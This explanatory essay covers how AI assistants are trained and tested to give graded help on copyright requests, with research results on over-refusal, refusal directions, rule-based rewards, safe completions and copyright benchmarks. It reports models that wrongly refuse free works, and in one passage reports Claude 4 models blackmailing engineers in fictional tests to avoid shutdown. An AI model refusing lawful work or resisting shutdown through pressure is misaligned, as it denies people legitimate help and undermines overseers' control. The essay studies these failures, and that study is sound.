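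The two example replies in Anthropic's prompt differ in how clearly they explain what the assistant can't do. The reply about *The Very Hungry Caterpillar* says that the caterpillar is a legally protected character, which is correct because the book dates from 1969. The reply about the hedgehog says only "That's Sonic, so I can't put him on the banner". This isn't false, but the parent can't tell whether the law or Anthropic prevents it.

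OpenAI has promised ChatGPT users "transparency into the important rules and reasons" behind its models' behaviour, and openness about significant changes to it. Hajdari and Keverenge both write that OpenAI made the change on authors' styles "quietly".

An assistant should also admit when the law is uncertain, but one sentence is usually enough. It can tell the user in Ohio, "The red shirt may be protected until the end of 2027," so they know what to avoid and for how long. They don't need to hear about the dispute over whether the shirt dates from 1931 or 1932 unless they ask. "Copyright is complicated, so consult a lawyer" is worse than no note, because it applies equally to every picture and people learn to skip it.

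An assistant should also be careful about how it describes its own work. Anthropic forbids Claude to call a drawing original if it includes a known character or a real name. A parent might not care about the label, but a greeting-card firm could rely on it and print ten thousand copies.

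## How is a model trained to respond in degrees?

Developers have to train an assistant to give partial help, such as drawing the 1926 Pooh and giving the true reason for leaving out his shirt. They usually start with fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate examples of good answers. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring system rates them, and the developers adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. If the examples and scores only distinguish helping from refusing, the model gets no practice at anything in between.

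### What comply-or-refuse labels teach

The simplest training data labels each request "comply" or "refuse". Suppose a company collects 1,000 requests that name a famous character, and its lawyers label 900 of them "refuse" because they ask for protected versions. A model that refuses every request naming a famous character matches 90% of the labels without learning when any version came out. Learning those dates is much harder and would help it match only the remaining 10%.

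The labels also leave out the reason for each decision. A request for Mickey Mouse could be labelled "refuse" because Mickey is famous, or because this particular design dates from 1940. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) says that such examples force a model to "reverse engineer" the behaviour its developers want, which takes more data and puts the boundary in the wrong places.

An imbalance in the training data can make a model refuse far too often. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes an OpenAI model that refused every harmless request in a test. People had rated sets of sample answers, but only a third of the sets for harmless requests included a refusal with a low rating, so the data contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones. These safety ratings made up only 1% of all the ratings. The researchers fixed the model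 by adding a refusal, rated as a bad answer, to the sample answers for every harmless request.

A copyright dataset could easily have the same fault. Lawyers will probably supply many examples of correctly refusing to draw Mickey as he appears in *Fantasia*, but may not think to include one where the model is wrong to refuse to draw the 1928 version.

### Turning refusal up or down

Research on models' internal workings suggests why general caution is a poor substitute for knowing the fact that decides a case. A model represents a request as a long list of numbers. Researchers can average these numbers over requests the model should refuse, then subtract the average for harmless requests. They call the result a direction, and adding it to the model's numbers as it runs makes refusal more likely.

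In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hateful requests, of requests with missing information and of tasks the model can't do. The directions were clearly different, with a typical similarity between 0.4 and 0.6 on a measure where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated ones. Yet adding any of them to three small open models had nearly the same effect, raising correct and needless refusals together. The choice of direction mostly changed how the model refused, such as whether it cited a policy or asked for more details.

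If copyright refusals work the same way, a company that makes its model more cautious about Disney's Pooh will also get more refusals to draw Milne's. But adding one direction, as the experiment did, is a crude change, and training can alter a model in finer ways. Refusal also has more than one component. When Joad and colleagues removed the safety direction, the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the requests that were incomplete or beyond their abilities.

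*ALTSTEER* (2026) deliberately leaves the decision to refuse unchanged and steers the wording of refusals toward explanations and constructive alternatives. This would improve a bare "I can't help with this picture", but it wouldn't correct a refusal to draw a character that is free to use.

Editing selected parts of a model separates harmful requests from harmless ones better than adding a refusal direction does. In *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) paired harmful and harmless requests on the same topic to find the parts of a model that matter most for refusal. They then changed less than 5% of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. On requests about crime, adding a refusal direction to one small model made it refuse 90.2% of the harmful requests and 68% of the harmless ones. The edited model refused 90.8%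 of the harmful requests and 2.8% of the harmless ones.

The edit did less well in what the researchers call grey areas. The refusal rate reached 92.8% for hateful requests in the best case, but never passed 67% for requests for unqualified health or legal advice. Copyright requests are probably closer to the advice requests, because the topic is ordinary and the answer depends on details.

### Rule-based rewards, 2024

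Mu and colleagues wanted to replace most of the human ratings with small yes-or-no questions. Does the answer contain a short apology? Does it refuse? Does it criticise the user? A second model, the grader, estimates the probability that each statement is true. The total reward for an answer is

R = R₀ + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N,

where R₀ is an ordinary helpfulness score, each φ is a number based on the grader's estimates, and each w is a weight. For every training request, a model writes one ideal answer, some flawed ones and an unacceptable one. The researchers then fit the weights so that the total reward puts these answers in the right order.

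The rules already allowed for more than two responses. Harmless requests were to get full help, requests for criminal advice were to get a brief refusal, and messages about self-harm were to get a sympathetic reply that withheld any method.

Experienced evaluators compared three versions of a large model. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the other two columns, so a model must avoid both kinds of mistake to score well.

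| Training | Answers without unsafe content | Harmless requests answered | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The gain over the helpfulness-only model looks small here, but it was much larger on unsafe requests from a public collection of chats, where the helpfulness-only model avoided unsafe content 69% of the time and the rule-based model 96%.

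A company could write similar questions for copyright, such as "Does the assistant say what it left out?", but they have to be easy to judge. The smallest grader that Mu and colleagues tried judged 44% of the statements correctly and the largest 94%, and the researchers warn that the method works less well for subjective tasks. For example, it is much harder to grade whether a verse comments on the original song than whether an answer contains an apology.

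Written questions can also prevent a mistake that human raters make. Some of OpenAI's raters preferred replies that gave an American suicide hotline, which doesn't help people in other countries. Similarly, raters in Ohio might reward an assistant for telling a reader in London that Milne's book has been free since 2022.

### Deliberative alignment, December 2024

OpenAI's next method taught the model the text of the rules. OpenAI designed it for reasoning models, which write out intermediate thoughts before they answer. The method has four steps.

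1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. Put the relevant rules in the system prompt, have the model reason about a request and answer it, and keep the examples that a scoring model approves.
3. Delete the rules from the prompts and fine-tune the model on what remains, so that it learns to recall the rules by itself.
4. Continue with reinforcement learning, using a scoring model that can read the rules.

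In the last step, the reward is the scoring model's score for how well the answer follows the written rules. OpenAI reported that o1, its first model trained this way, resisted attempts to trick it better than GPT-4o did and refused fewer harmless requests. OpenAI also said the training carried over well to unfamiliar safety problems.

OpenAI didn't release the rules or the training data, so outside researchers made their own. *STAR-1* (2025) has a written policy for each of eight safety categories, and the openly available model DeepSeek-R1 produced the reasoning and answers.

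The method seems well suited to copyright terms, because a model can calculate with a short rule such as "95 years from publication." It would work equally well for teaching a bad rule, so a model that has learned "before 1929" may reason carefully about a request for a song from 1930 and still refuse it.

Written reasoning can also show a developer whether the model considered the publication date or only the famous name. This check is becoming less dependable. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A model might work out a publication date, or react to a name, without mentioning either in its written reasoning.

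### Safe completions, August 2025

If a model's rules are about the request, the model can know them and still react to the wrong thing. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's o3, which was trained with deliberative alignment, two requests for the same technical details about setting off a firework charge from a distance. o3 fully answered the one written in neutral engineering language but refused the one that began "Tell me how to light".

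The copyright equivalent would be a model that refuses to draw "Disney's Winnie-the-Pooh" but draws "a plump yellow honey-loving bear in a small red shirt", even though the two pictures might be identical.

Safe-completion training keeps the first stage of deliberative alignment but teaches three responses: a direct answer, a partial answer that stays within the rules, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests something else. In the reinforcement stage, the reward is

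r = h × s.

Here s runs from 0 for a serious violation to 1 for an answer that fully follows the rules, and h runs from 0 to 1 for helpfulness. An answer can get a high h by doing what the user asked or, if the rules forbid that, by offering a good alternative. A refusal that offers no alternative is safe but gets a low h.

The best comparison used two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training, one trained on refusals and the other on safe completions. Human reviewers judged their answers to 2,000 requests, many of them about illegal acts. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of the comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%. The proportion of clearly unsafe answers was a third lower for the safe-completion model.

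OpenAI also trained GPT-5 this way. On questions related to biological weapons, 14.7% of its unsafe answers could have caused moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways, so the training may not explain the whole improvement.

The product rule has a weakness when the model is unsure of a fact. Suppose that in 2026 a user asks for a song's lyrics, and the model thinks it equally likely that the song dates from 1930 or 1931. Reciting the lyrics earns 1 if the song is free and 0 if it isn't, or 0.5 on average. A summary with an explanation is safe either way but might earn only 0.4. Training would therefore push the model to guess, because a serious violation scores no worse than a useless answer. This conflicts with the earlier draft clause, which requires 90% certainty before an assistant recites a whole lyric.

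### From dangerous requests to copyright

OpenAI tested these methods mostly on dangerous or offensive requests. Mu and colleagues covered erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. Yuan and colleagues used about 9,000 requests on illegal acts, erotic content, hate speech and private data. Neither experiment included copyright as a category, so we can only infer that the methods would work for copyright requests.

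Training a model to respond in degrees may be difficult for protected works. A partial answer about explosives becomes safer as it loses detail, but a rough sketch of Sonic still shows a protected character. The model has to learn which elements to leave out, not just to be vaguer.

An answer alone often doesn't show whether it is lawful. Bomb instructions are dangerous in any country, but a Shepard drawing from 1926 is free to copy in the United States and still protected in the United Kingdom. A scoring model for copyright would need the country, the date and the intended use as inputs, along with the finished picture.

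### Does the training carry over to new cases?

A company can't write a training example for every character, so it matters whether a model trained on examples about Pooh and Mickey also handles requests about Popeye correctly. The best recent evidence on whether training carries over to new cases comes from work on a more alarming problem, blackmail. In tests set in fictional companies, some of Anthropic's Claude 4 models blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down.

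Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in situations very similar to those in the test. The rate of bad behaviour on the test fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the assistant's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. But training on cases like the test didn't reduce bad behaviour in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues call this risky, because the test stops detecting a problem that is still there.

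A less obvious dataset, in which users asked for advice about their own ethical dilemmas, worked better. One of the sample topics was a copyright dispute over AI-generated content. This dataset matched the best result from the test-like examples with about 3 million tokens (word fragments) instead of 85 million, and the model also did better on the broader audit. The most important step in making the dataset was having Claude rewrite each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution. Without that step, the rate of bad behaviour was 19% instead of about 1%.

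Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a specification before the usual fine-tuning. Two models with identical fine-tuning then adopted different values, depending on which specification the documents described. Examples of an assistant refusing to draw the 1940 Mickey might likewise teach one model to follow copyright terms and another to do whatever Disney would prefer.

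Anthropic hasn't solved the general problem of making trained behaviour carry over to new situations. Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. OpenAI similarly warns that its own models may produce the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then go wrong elsewhere. It says deliberative alignment helps but is "not a complete solution".

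None of these studies measured how models handle copyright, but they make it doubtful that a few hundred corrected answers about Pooh would teach a model much about other characters. They also suggest that examples should include the reason for the answer, such as the year of first publication and the length of the copyright term.

### A data pipeline for copyright requests

A company could combine these methods in five steps. The design below is a proposal that nobody has tested.

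1. Collect facts about works: when each feature first appeared, when the creators died, whether anyone renewed the copyright, and where each fact comes from.
2. Write matched pairs, meaning two requests that differ in one decisive fact.
3. Write a target response for each, chosen from the whole range between full help and refusal.
4. Have several lawyers review the targets independently, and keep their disagreements.
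5. Train the model with a reward that penalises both wrong compliance and over-refusal.

The model should probably learn the facts from ordinary documents, such as short articles about a character's history. Kutasov and colleagues found that documents taught facts about Claude's constitution better than question-and-answer chats did. They suspect that chats full of unfamiliar facts can also teach an assistant to make facts up. An invented publication date would be particularly harmful here.

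For the fifth step, let h be the helpfulness of an answer from 0 to 1, and q the probability that it infringes. Let W be how many times worse it is to comply wrongly than to refuse a lawful request. A suitable reward is

r = h − (1 + W)q.

Full help then scores 1 if the request is lawful and −W if it is unlawful, while a bare refusal scores 0. With W = 9, the value used in the draft clause for whole lyrics, reciting a song is better than a bare refusal only if q, the probability that the request is unlawful, is below 0.1. At q = 0.5, reciting the song scores −4 on average, so guessing is no longer better than refusing.

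### One pair, from facts to reward

Suppose an American school asks for a poster of Frankenstein's monster "with the flat head and the neck bolts" for its play. Both requests in the pair use exactly these words, and both system prompts give the user's location as the United States. One prompt gives the date as 15 December 2026 and the other as 15 January 2027.

The school asked for a monster with the flat head and bolts from Universal's film, which enters the public domain on 1 January 2027. The target response is to draw that monster if the request comes in January, and until then to draw the creature from Mary Shelley's novel with a note that the film's design will be free in January.

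Three lawyers reviewing the December answers might agree about the full film design but disagree about a monster with a flat head and no bolts. Two might think it still copies the film, while the third thinks a flat head is too minor a feature to own. It would then be better to set q at two-thirds than to take a majority vote, which would teach the model that this case is as clear as the others. The company should also choose lawyers who have worked for both owners and users, since a panel from one film studio might agree for the wrong reason.

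A wrongly copied picture probably does less harm than a whole lyric, so take W = 4 here instead of 9. With made-up scores for helpfulness, the rewards are:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Reward in December | Reward in January |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film design | 1 | −4 | 1 |
| Flat head without bolts | 0.8 | −2.5 | 0.8 |
| Shelley's creature | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A model that uses the date earns 0.6 in December and 1 in January, an average of 0.8. One that always draws the film's monster averages −1.5, and one that always refuses averages 0.

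But a model that ignores the date and always draws Shelley's creature averages 0.6, three-quarters of the best possible score. The safer variant has become a new kind of over-refusal, which the reward barely discourages. The company can fix this by scoring the variant lower when the user could lawfully have had the original. If Shelley's creature scores only 0.3 in January, a model that always draws it averages 0.45.

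The model could also learn to say yes whenever the date is in January, which would make the date another surface cue, as the famous name was. To prevent this, the dataset needs pairs in which the date changes and the answer doesn't, such as requests for Sonic, who is protected in both months. It also needs pairs that change a different fact, such as the country or the target of a joke.

### Weights, prompt, retrieval or filter

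Training builds the behaviour into the model's weights, but a company can also produce some of it with a system prompt, a database that the assistant searches, or a filter that checks the finished answer.

| Place | Cost | Updating | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | High once, almost nothing per request | Slow; needs new training and tests | Old facts, or reliance on surface cues |
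| System prompt | Cheap to write; adds text to every conversation | Minutes | Stale or conflicting instructions |
| Retrieval of legal status | Upkeep of records and a search for each relevant request | One record at a time | Wrong version, wrong country or an owner's exaggerated claim |
| Output filter | A check on every answer | Usually quick | Blocks free versions, or misses unfamiliar copies |

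Kasliwal and colleagues argue for changing the model's weights because the company pays for that once, while methods that act at runtime add a cost to every answer. For example, if a training update cost $100,000 and a search cost a fifth of a cent, the update would be cheaper after 50 million relevant requests. But if the update teaches the model which works are free, some of that knowledge goes out of date every January, and the company has to pay again. By contrast, Chang and colleagues argue that frequent policy changes make repeated retraining impractical.

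The two arguments apply to different parts of the task. A model needs to calculate copyright terms, recognise parodies and choose safer variants in millions of conversations, and the methods for doing so change slowly, so these skills belong in the weights. Publication dates, renewals and new court rulings belong in a database that gives a source and a country for each entry. The system prompt is the natural place for today's date, any licence a business holds and what the business knows about its customers.

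A filter is most useful for catching whole lyrics and near-exact copies of pictures, because it can compare the answer with a collection of protected works. It is bad at identifying parody, and it has no information about the country or purpose of the request unless the company supplies it.

A model also needs training to use retrieval well. It may find the right record and still give the older answer stored in its weights, or it may look up *Hamlet* every time someone quotes a line. Developers can include training pairs in which a correct record contradicts what the model learned earlier, and pairs about works so old that a search adds nothing.

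When several of these parts work together, the company should record which one changed or blocked an answer. Otherwise, if a name-matching filter blocks a drawing of the 1926 Pooh, developers who see only the refusal may retrain a model that had drawn the correct version.

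## What have tests on free and protected works found?

Since 2024, researchers have asked models to recite old and new books, translate protected text that a user supplies, and draw famous characters. Most of the models they tested date from 2023 to 2025, and newer ones have replaced them, so the results are a better guide to the kinds of mistakes models make than to how often current models make them.

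### Forty books and a German threshold

A model that never recites protected text may have learned to withhold it, or it may not have memorized any books. In *LLMs and Memorization*, Mueller, Görge and colleagues (2024) tried to tell these cases apart by asking seven models for both protected and free text. They chose 20 protected books, such as *To Kill a Mockingbird*, and 20 public-domain books, such as *Moby Dick*, from lists of bestsellers and popular downloads. They used 1,147 prompts to request as much of the original text as possible, such as a complete first chapter.

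The researchers treated any match longer than 160 characters, about two lines of print, as a possible infringement. The figure comes from a German law on platforms where users share content, which presumes under certain conditions that copying up to that much of a text is lawful. Their threshold is stricter than the law, because a longer passage isn't presumed lawful but may still be a lawful quotation.

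To measure how specifically a model withheld protected text, they divided the protected text it copied by the free text it copied:

ratio = protected characters per book / free characters per book.

| Model | Protected characters per book | Free characters per book | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 775 | 33,034 | 0.023 |
| GPT-3.5 | 62 | 2,716 | 0.023 |
| Alpaca | 4 | 159 | 0.022 |
| Luminous | 6 | 218 | 0.028 |
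| Vicuna | 522 | 3,447 | 0.151 |
| Llama 2 | 697 | 1,899 | 0.367 |
| OpenGPT-X | 0.3 | 0 | None |

GPT-4 copied about 43 times as much free text as protected text. Alpaca had almost the same ratio, but it rarely produced a long passage from any book, so the ratio alone is a poor guide to how useful a model is. The ratio can also make a model look more careful than it is. Mueller and colleagues think excerpts from old books are more common in training data, so a model might recite more of them even if nobody had trained it to consider copyright.

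The researchers also read and labelled at least 260 answers per model for each group of books. GPT-4 wrongly supplied protected text in about 7% of answers and wrongly refused free text in 18% to 19%. GPT-3.5 wrongly supplied protected text in 1% and wrongly refused free text in 35% to 91%. That last range is probably wide because it depends on whether one counts refusals that didn't mention copyright.

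GPT-4 sometimes gave the correct publication date of a public-domain book and then labeled the book as protected. The model had the date but failed to apply the copyright term to it, so more facts about publication dates wouldn't have corrected the mistake.

In a smaller check on GPT-4 and Llama 2, about a tenth of the answers combined a refusal to quote a protected book with other help, such as a summary. Mueller and colleagues considered this a reasonable way to respect copyright and still help the user.

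One test classed a book as free if its author had died before 1954, in line with the European copyright term. That rule would count *Nineteen Eighty-Four* as free, although it is still protected in the United States. A model that correctly refused to recite it to a user there would appear to have made a mistake.

### Books that are free in only some countries

*SHIELD* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested this problem with 20 books that are protected in some countries and free in others. It also used 50 books protected in most countries, 100 free books, 100 free poems and the lyrics of 100 heavily streamed songs. A typical prompt was a request for the first 100 words of a named book.

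The table gives refusal rates for five of the eight models, averaged over these direct requests and a second type of prompt.

| Model | Protected books | Protected lyrics | Free books | Free poems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 75% | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 58.5% | 2% | 1.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10% | 48% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0% | 2.5% | 17% | 14.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5% | 3% | 4% | 1.5% |

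Claude 3 Haiku refused requests for free and protected books equally often. In one example, Claude 3 declined to give the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities*, published in 1859, saying it was "copyrighted material". Gemini 1.5 Pro refused requests for free books more often than for protected ones. GPT-4o distinguished the two groups best, and when asked directly it refused requests for 98% of the protected books. These models are all now out of date.

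For the 20 books with mixed status, GPT-3.5 Turbo refused 5% of direct requests and GPT-4o refused 80%. Claude 3 Haiku refused them all, while both Gemini models and Llama 3 refused none. Liu and colleagues describe the rise in refusals from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o as an improvement, but also say it is debatable whether a model should provide these texts.

The prompts didn't name a country, so we can't tell which of these refusals were right. GPT-4o behaved roughly as if it were following the strictest country's law, so it would usually have refused a lawful text to a reader in a country where the book was free.

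Liu and colleagues also built a remedy that needs no retraining, using software that detects text from a known work, checks the work's status on the web and tells the model whether to refuse. With it, GPT-4o's refusals of protected books rose from 49% to 100%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 0% to 92%. A case study found no additional refusals of free texts. But GPT-4o now refused every request for the books with mixed status, so looking up a work's status didn't make the answer depend on the country.

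The refusal rates also include some helpful answers, because the researchers identified refusals by stock phrases such as "I apologize". An answer that apologised and then summarised the book counted as a refusal.

### Text that comes with a copyright notice

People also paste text into a chat and ask for a translation or a shorter version. Xu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Know to Respect Copyright Notice?*, tested whether a copyright notice on such text changes what a model does. They took passages from books, film scripts, news articles and software documentation, and presented each with its original notice, with the words "All Rights Reserved" or with no notice. They asked six models to repeat, extract, paraphrase or translate the text, in 43,200 queries overall.

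Five of the six models behaved almost the same whatever the notice said. The exception, GPT-4 Turbo, copied somewhat less when there was a notice, especially a detailed one. Across all conditions, it refused 53% of requests to repeat a passage, 19% of those to translate one and none of those to paraphrase one. Companies have since released newer versions of every model family tested.

Xu and colleagues consider it a failure that the other five models ignored the copyright notices. But a notice seldom settles whether a work is legally protected. A modern work is protected without one, and an old notice stays on the page after the copyright has expired. A model that ignores notices might therefore be right or wrong in every case. The test can't show which, because all the passages were protected.

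It also can't show whether a particular translation was lawful. Translating a page to understand it is different from publishing the translation, and under OpenAI's rules an assistant should usually help with text that a user supplies. The researchers said that they weren't making a strict legal judgement and counted all four tasks as potentially infringing.

Adding the word "copyrighted" to each request and repeating a warning ten times reduced GPT-4 Turbo's copying. The warning was not to follow instructions if the text contained copyrighted content. It would also discourage the model from helping a critic who wanted to quote one sentence in a review.

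*Bridging the Copyright Gap* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test on photographs and screenshots of text. The team gave 12 models that can read images 50,000 pairs of a request and a protected text, using the same four tasks. Any notice appeared either in the image or in the accompanying text. The table shows average refusal rates for the four commercial models, with and without CopyGuard, the team's remedy.

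| Model | No notice | Original notice in text | Original notice in image | No notice, with CopyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62% | 73% | 62% | 77% |
| GPT-4o mini | 22% | 29% | 29% | 66% |
| Claude 3.7 | 7% | 28% | 20% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 1% | 4% | 1% | 62% |

The other eight models, whose weights anyone can download, refused between 2.5% and 7.3% of requests when there was no notice. GPT-4o refused most often. It refused 95% of requests to translate but only 8% of requests to paraphrase, although a close paraphrase can also be an unlicensed adaptation. These models also have newer successors.

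CopyGuard reads the text in the image and looks for a copyright notice. If there isn't one, it searches the web for the source and its copyright status. If it judges the request risky, it also warns the model and suggests an alternative such as a summary. This is close to the lookup described in the section on training.

CopyGuard treats any page with a copyright notice as protected. It could therefore refuse to provide the text when a user photographs a page from a 1926 book with its original notice, even though that text is now free in the United States. The software would do better to use the year in the notice to calculate when the copyright expires.

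The researchers ran a small test for this kind of over-refusal. CopyGuard caused no refusals in sets of 80 interactions with free material, or when users asked for summaries of protected texts or comments on them. This is encouraging, but with samples this small, the true refusal rate could still be nearly 4%. The team also reports that models it fine-tuned to be more aware of copyright often rejected any text they encountered. That supports keeping a work's legal status in a database instead of relying on training alone.

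### When a plumber becomes Mario

*Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024; presented at ICLR 2025) introduced CopyCat, the main test for pictures. CopyCat uses 50 well-known characters, including Batman, Mario and Elsa, and gives an image generator two scores.

The first score, DETECT, is the number of characters that GPT-4V recognises in the pictures, so lower is better. GPT-4V was right 82.5% of the time. The second, CONS, measures how well the pictures match the user's general request. For Mickey Mouse, another model estimates the probability that the picture shows "a cartoon mouse", and CONS is the average of these probabilities over all the characters. A generator that refused every request would get a perfect DETECT score but a bad CONS score.

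Image generators can produce protected characters that the user hasn't named, so a user could receive one without asking for it. The words "videogame, plumber" consistently produced Mario. Playground v2.5, the main generator in the study, produced about 48% of the characters from descriptions of about 60 words that left out the name. The commercial generator DALL·E 3 blocked requests that used names but still drew some characters from descriptions.

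The researchers tested two remedies. In prompt rewriting, a language model replaces the request with a more general description before the generator sees it. A negative prompt lists things to keep out of the picture, such as Mario's name and his red hat. Playground v2.5 produced these results when users asked for characters by name:

| Remedy | Characters recognised, out of 50 | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
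| None | 30.3 | 0.75 |
| Rewriting | 14.3 | 0.80 |
| Negative prompt | 20.7 | 0.72 |
| Both | 4.3 | 0.81 |

Rewriting alone often failed because the new description kept too much of the character. One rewritten request for Mario dropped his name but still included a moustache, a red cap and blue overalls. Combining the two remedies worked much better. On three other image generators, it cut the number of recognised characters from 25–34 to 2–5, and consistency stayed the same or rose. A video generator still produced 11 characters, down from 28.

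The consistency score measures only part of what a user wants. Any cartoon mouse can score well, even if the user wanted Mickey. The skateboarding axolotl that Anthropic's prompt recommends for the hedgehog banner would score low because it isn't a hedgehog.

CopyCat's checker also doesn't separate free versions of a character from protected ones. It would probably count a faithful drawing of the 1928 Mickey from *Steamboat Willie* as a failure, although that version was already free in the United States when the researchers published CopyCat. A company that trained its generator only to reduce the number of failures would also teach it to avoid free characters.

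### Choosing the most ordinary picture

Chiba-Okabe and Su (2024), in *Tackling Copyright Issues in AI Image Generation Through Originality Estimation and Genericization*, added another step to the two remedies. Their method, PREGen, is based on the idea that copyright protects distinctive expression more strongly than common expression. It writes 20 versions of the cleaned-up request, makes a picture from each and gives the user only the most ordinary picture.

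To find that picture, PREGen measures how different each picture is from the others. For n pictures, the score of picture i is

(1 / (n − 1)) × Σ d(i, j),

where d(i, j) is the distance between pictures i and j, and the sum runs over all the other pictures. PREGen picks the lowest score. If one picture of a man with a moustache has Mario's cap and overalls and the rest don't, it will usually be far from the others, so the user won't see it.

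The next table gives the CopyCat scores when users asked for characters by name. In each cell, the first number is how many of the 50 characters were recognised and the second is consistency.

| Generator | No remedy | Rewriting and negative prompt | PREGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playground v2.5 | 39.3; 0.75 | 6.7; 0.79 | 3.3; 0.79 |
| PixArt-α | 28.0; 0.69 | 2.7; 0.79 | 1.0; 0.79 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 41.3; 0.74 | 1.3; 0.75 | 0.3; 0.77 |

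PREGen at least halved the number of characters that remained after the two older remedies. When users described characters without naming them, the three generators each produced about 13 or 14 characters without any remedy. With PREGen, two generators produced none and the third produced one on average. Consistency fell slightly in these cases, from about 0.78 to between 0.72 and 0.77. Playground's starting score is higher here than in the CopyCat study, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable.

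One drawback of PREGen is that a company has to generate 20 pictures to deliver one. With only ten, it still matched or beat the two older remedies, but its results tended to improve with more pictures. The tests also relied on the assumption that another program had already identified the character to avoid. If nearly all the pictures show Mario, as can happen with the phrase "Italian plumber", the most ordinary picture is one of Mario, and the selection step makes things worse. The chosen picture may also match the details of the user's request less closely.

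In one example, Chiba-Okabe and Su asked for "a chubby, golden-yellow bear with a red shirt" and found that the selection step suppressed the pictures most like Winnie-the-Pooh. This would help avoid copying Disney's design, but it wouldn't help the user in Ohio get the Pooh from the 1926 book. That bear is distinctive too, and PREGen has no information about which distinctive features are free.

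### Tests of OpenAI's own rules

OpenAI has tested more recent models against its whole Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 prompts that cover 225 points in the document. GPT-5 Thinking grades each answer five times from 1 to 7, and an answer counts as compliant if its median score is 6 or 7.

| Model | Overall compliance |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| o3 | 80% |
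| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

We can learn very little about copyright from these figures. Each point has fewer than three prompts on average, and OpenAI compares the models by the document's main sections, each of which covers many subjects. A model could improve its section score while getting worse at public-domain songs. The prompts cover only text, so they don't test drawings. Guo and Wolfe warn readers not to take the absolute scores too seriously, because the prompts aren't weighted by importance or by how often people make such requests.

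A low score may also mean that a rule is new. The Model Spec usually describes behaviour up to about three months ahead of OpenAI's current models, so their training may not yet reflect the rule.

A test based on a specification can penalise a useful partial answer. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), an outside audit, tested 16 models with 20 prompts for each of 46 statements from OpenAI's Model Spec. At the time, one statement said a refusal should typically be a single sentence with a brief apology. GPT models did well on it, while Claude models did badly because many of their refusals were longer and included commentary that could seem judgemental. An assistant that declined to recite a song from 1931 and explained that it would become free in January might have lost marks for the same reason.

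The judges in that audit also sometimes followed a rule's wording at the expense of its purpose. They marked down answers that explained how to perform CPR because the rule on preventing imminent harm called for disclaimers and generic advice. A judge that applied "respect creators" just as literally might approve of every refusal to quote a song, even when the song is free to use.

### Requests that these studies left out

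None of these studies asked a model for the free version of a character who also has a protected version, such as the 1926 Pooh. The studies by Mueller and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues did include free works, but only written ones. Many of those works are also far from the line between free and protected. A model can tell *Moby Dick* from *Harry Potter* by their age and style, without knowing the length of any copyright term. Songs from 1930 and 1931 would be a much harder test.

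The studies didn't measure how models handle parody either. They recorded how much a model copied or whether it refused, but not whether the copied words made fun of the original. The reply to the 2015 ballad could therefore score worse than a bland song that borrows no lines, even though it is probably fair use.

They also didn't test whether a model changes its answer when the user's country changes or when a copyright expires on 1 January. The results for books with mixed status come closest, but those tests didn't mention a country for the model to adapt to.

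The tests also did not measure whether users found partial help useful. CopyCat's consistency score can show that a picture contains a bear, but not whether a parent would find that bear good enough for an invitation.

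## How can graded behaviour be tested fairly?

Suppose a test contains 100 requests, and an assistant should help with half of them and decline the rest. An assistant that refuses everything scores 50%, and so does one that helps with everything.

The test is more informative if each request is paired with another that differs in one legally decisive fact, and the assistant gets credit only when it handles both correctly. An assistant that always refuses then scores zero, because it fails the lawful half of every pair. One that guesses at random gets a quarter of the pairs right on average (½ × ½), so a score near 25% is no evidence of legal knowledge.

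### What a refusal rate hides

Research on dangerous requests shows how far a refusal rate can mislead. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, gave 19 models 47 sets of three requests about protein design. Within each set the task stayed the same, but the protein came from a harmless, a riskier or a tightly controlled source. They measured how well a model told the extremes apart by

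J = share of the riskiest requests refused − share of the harmless requests refused.

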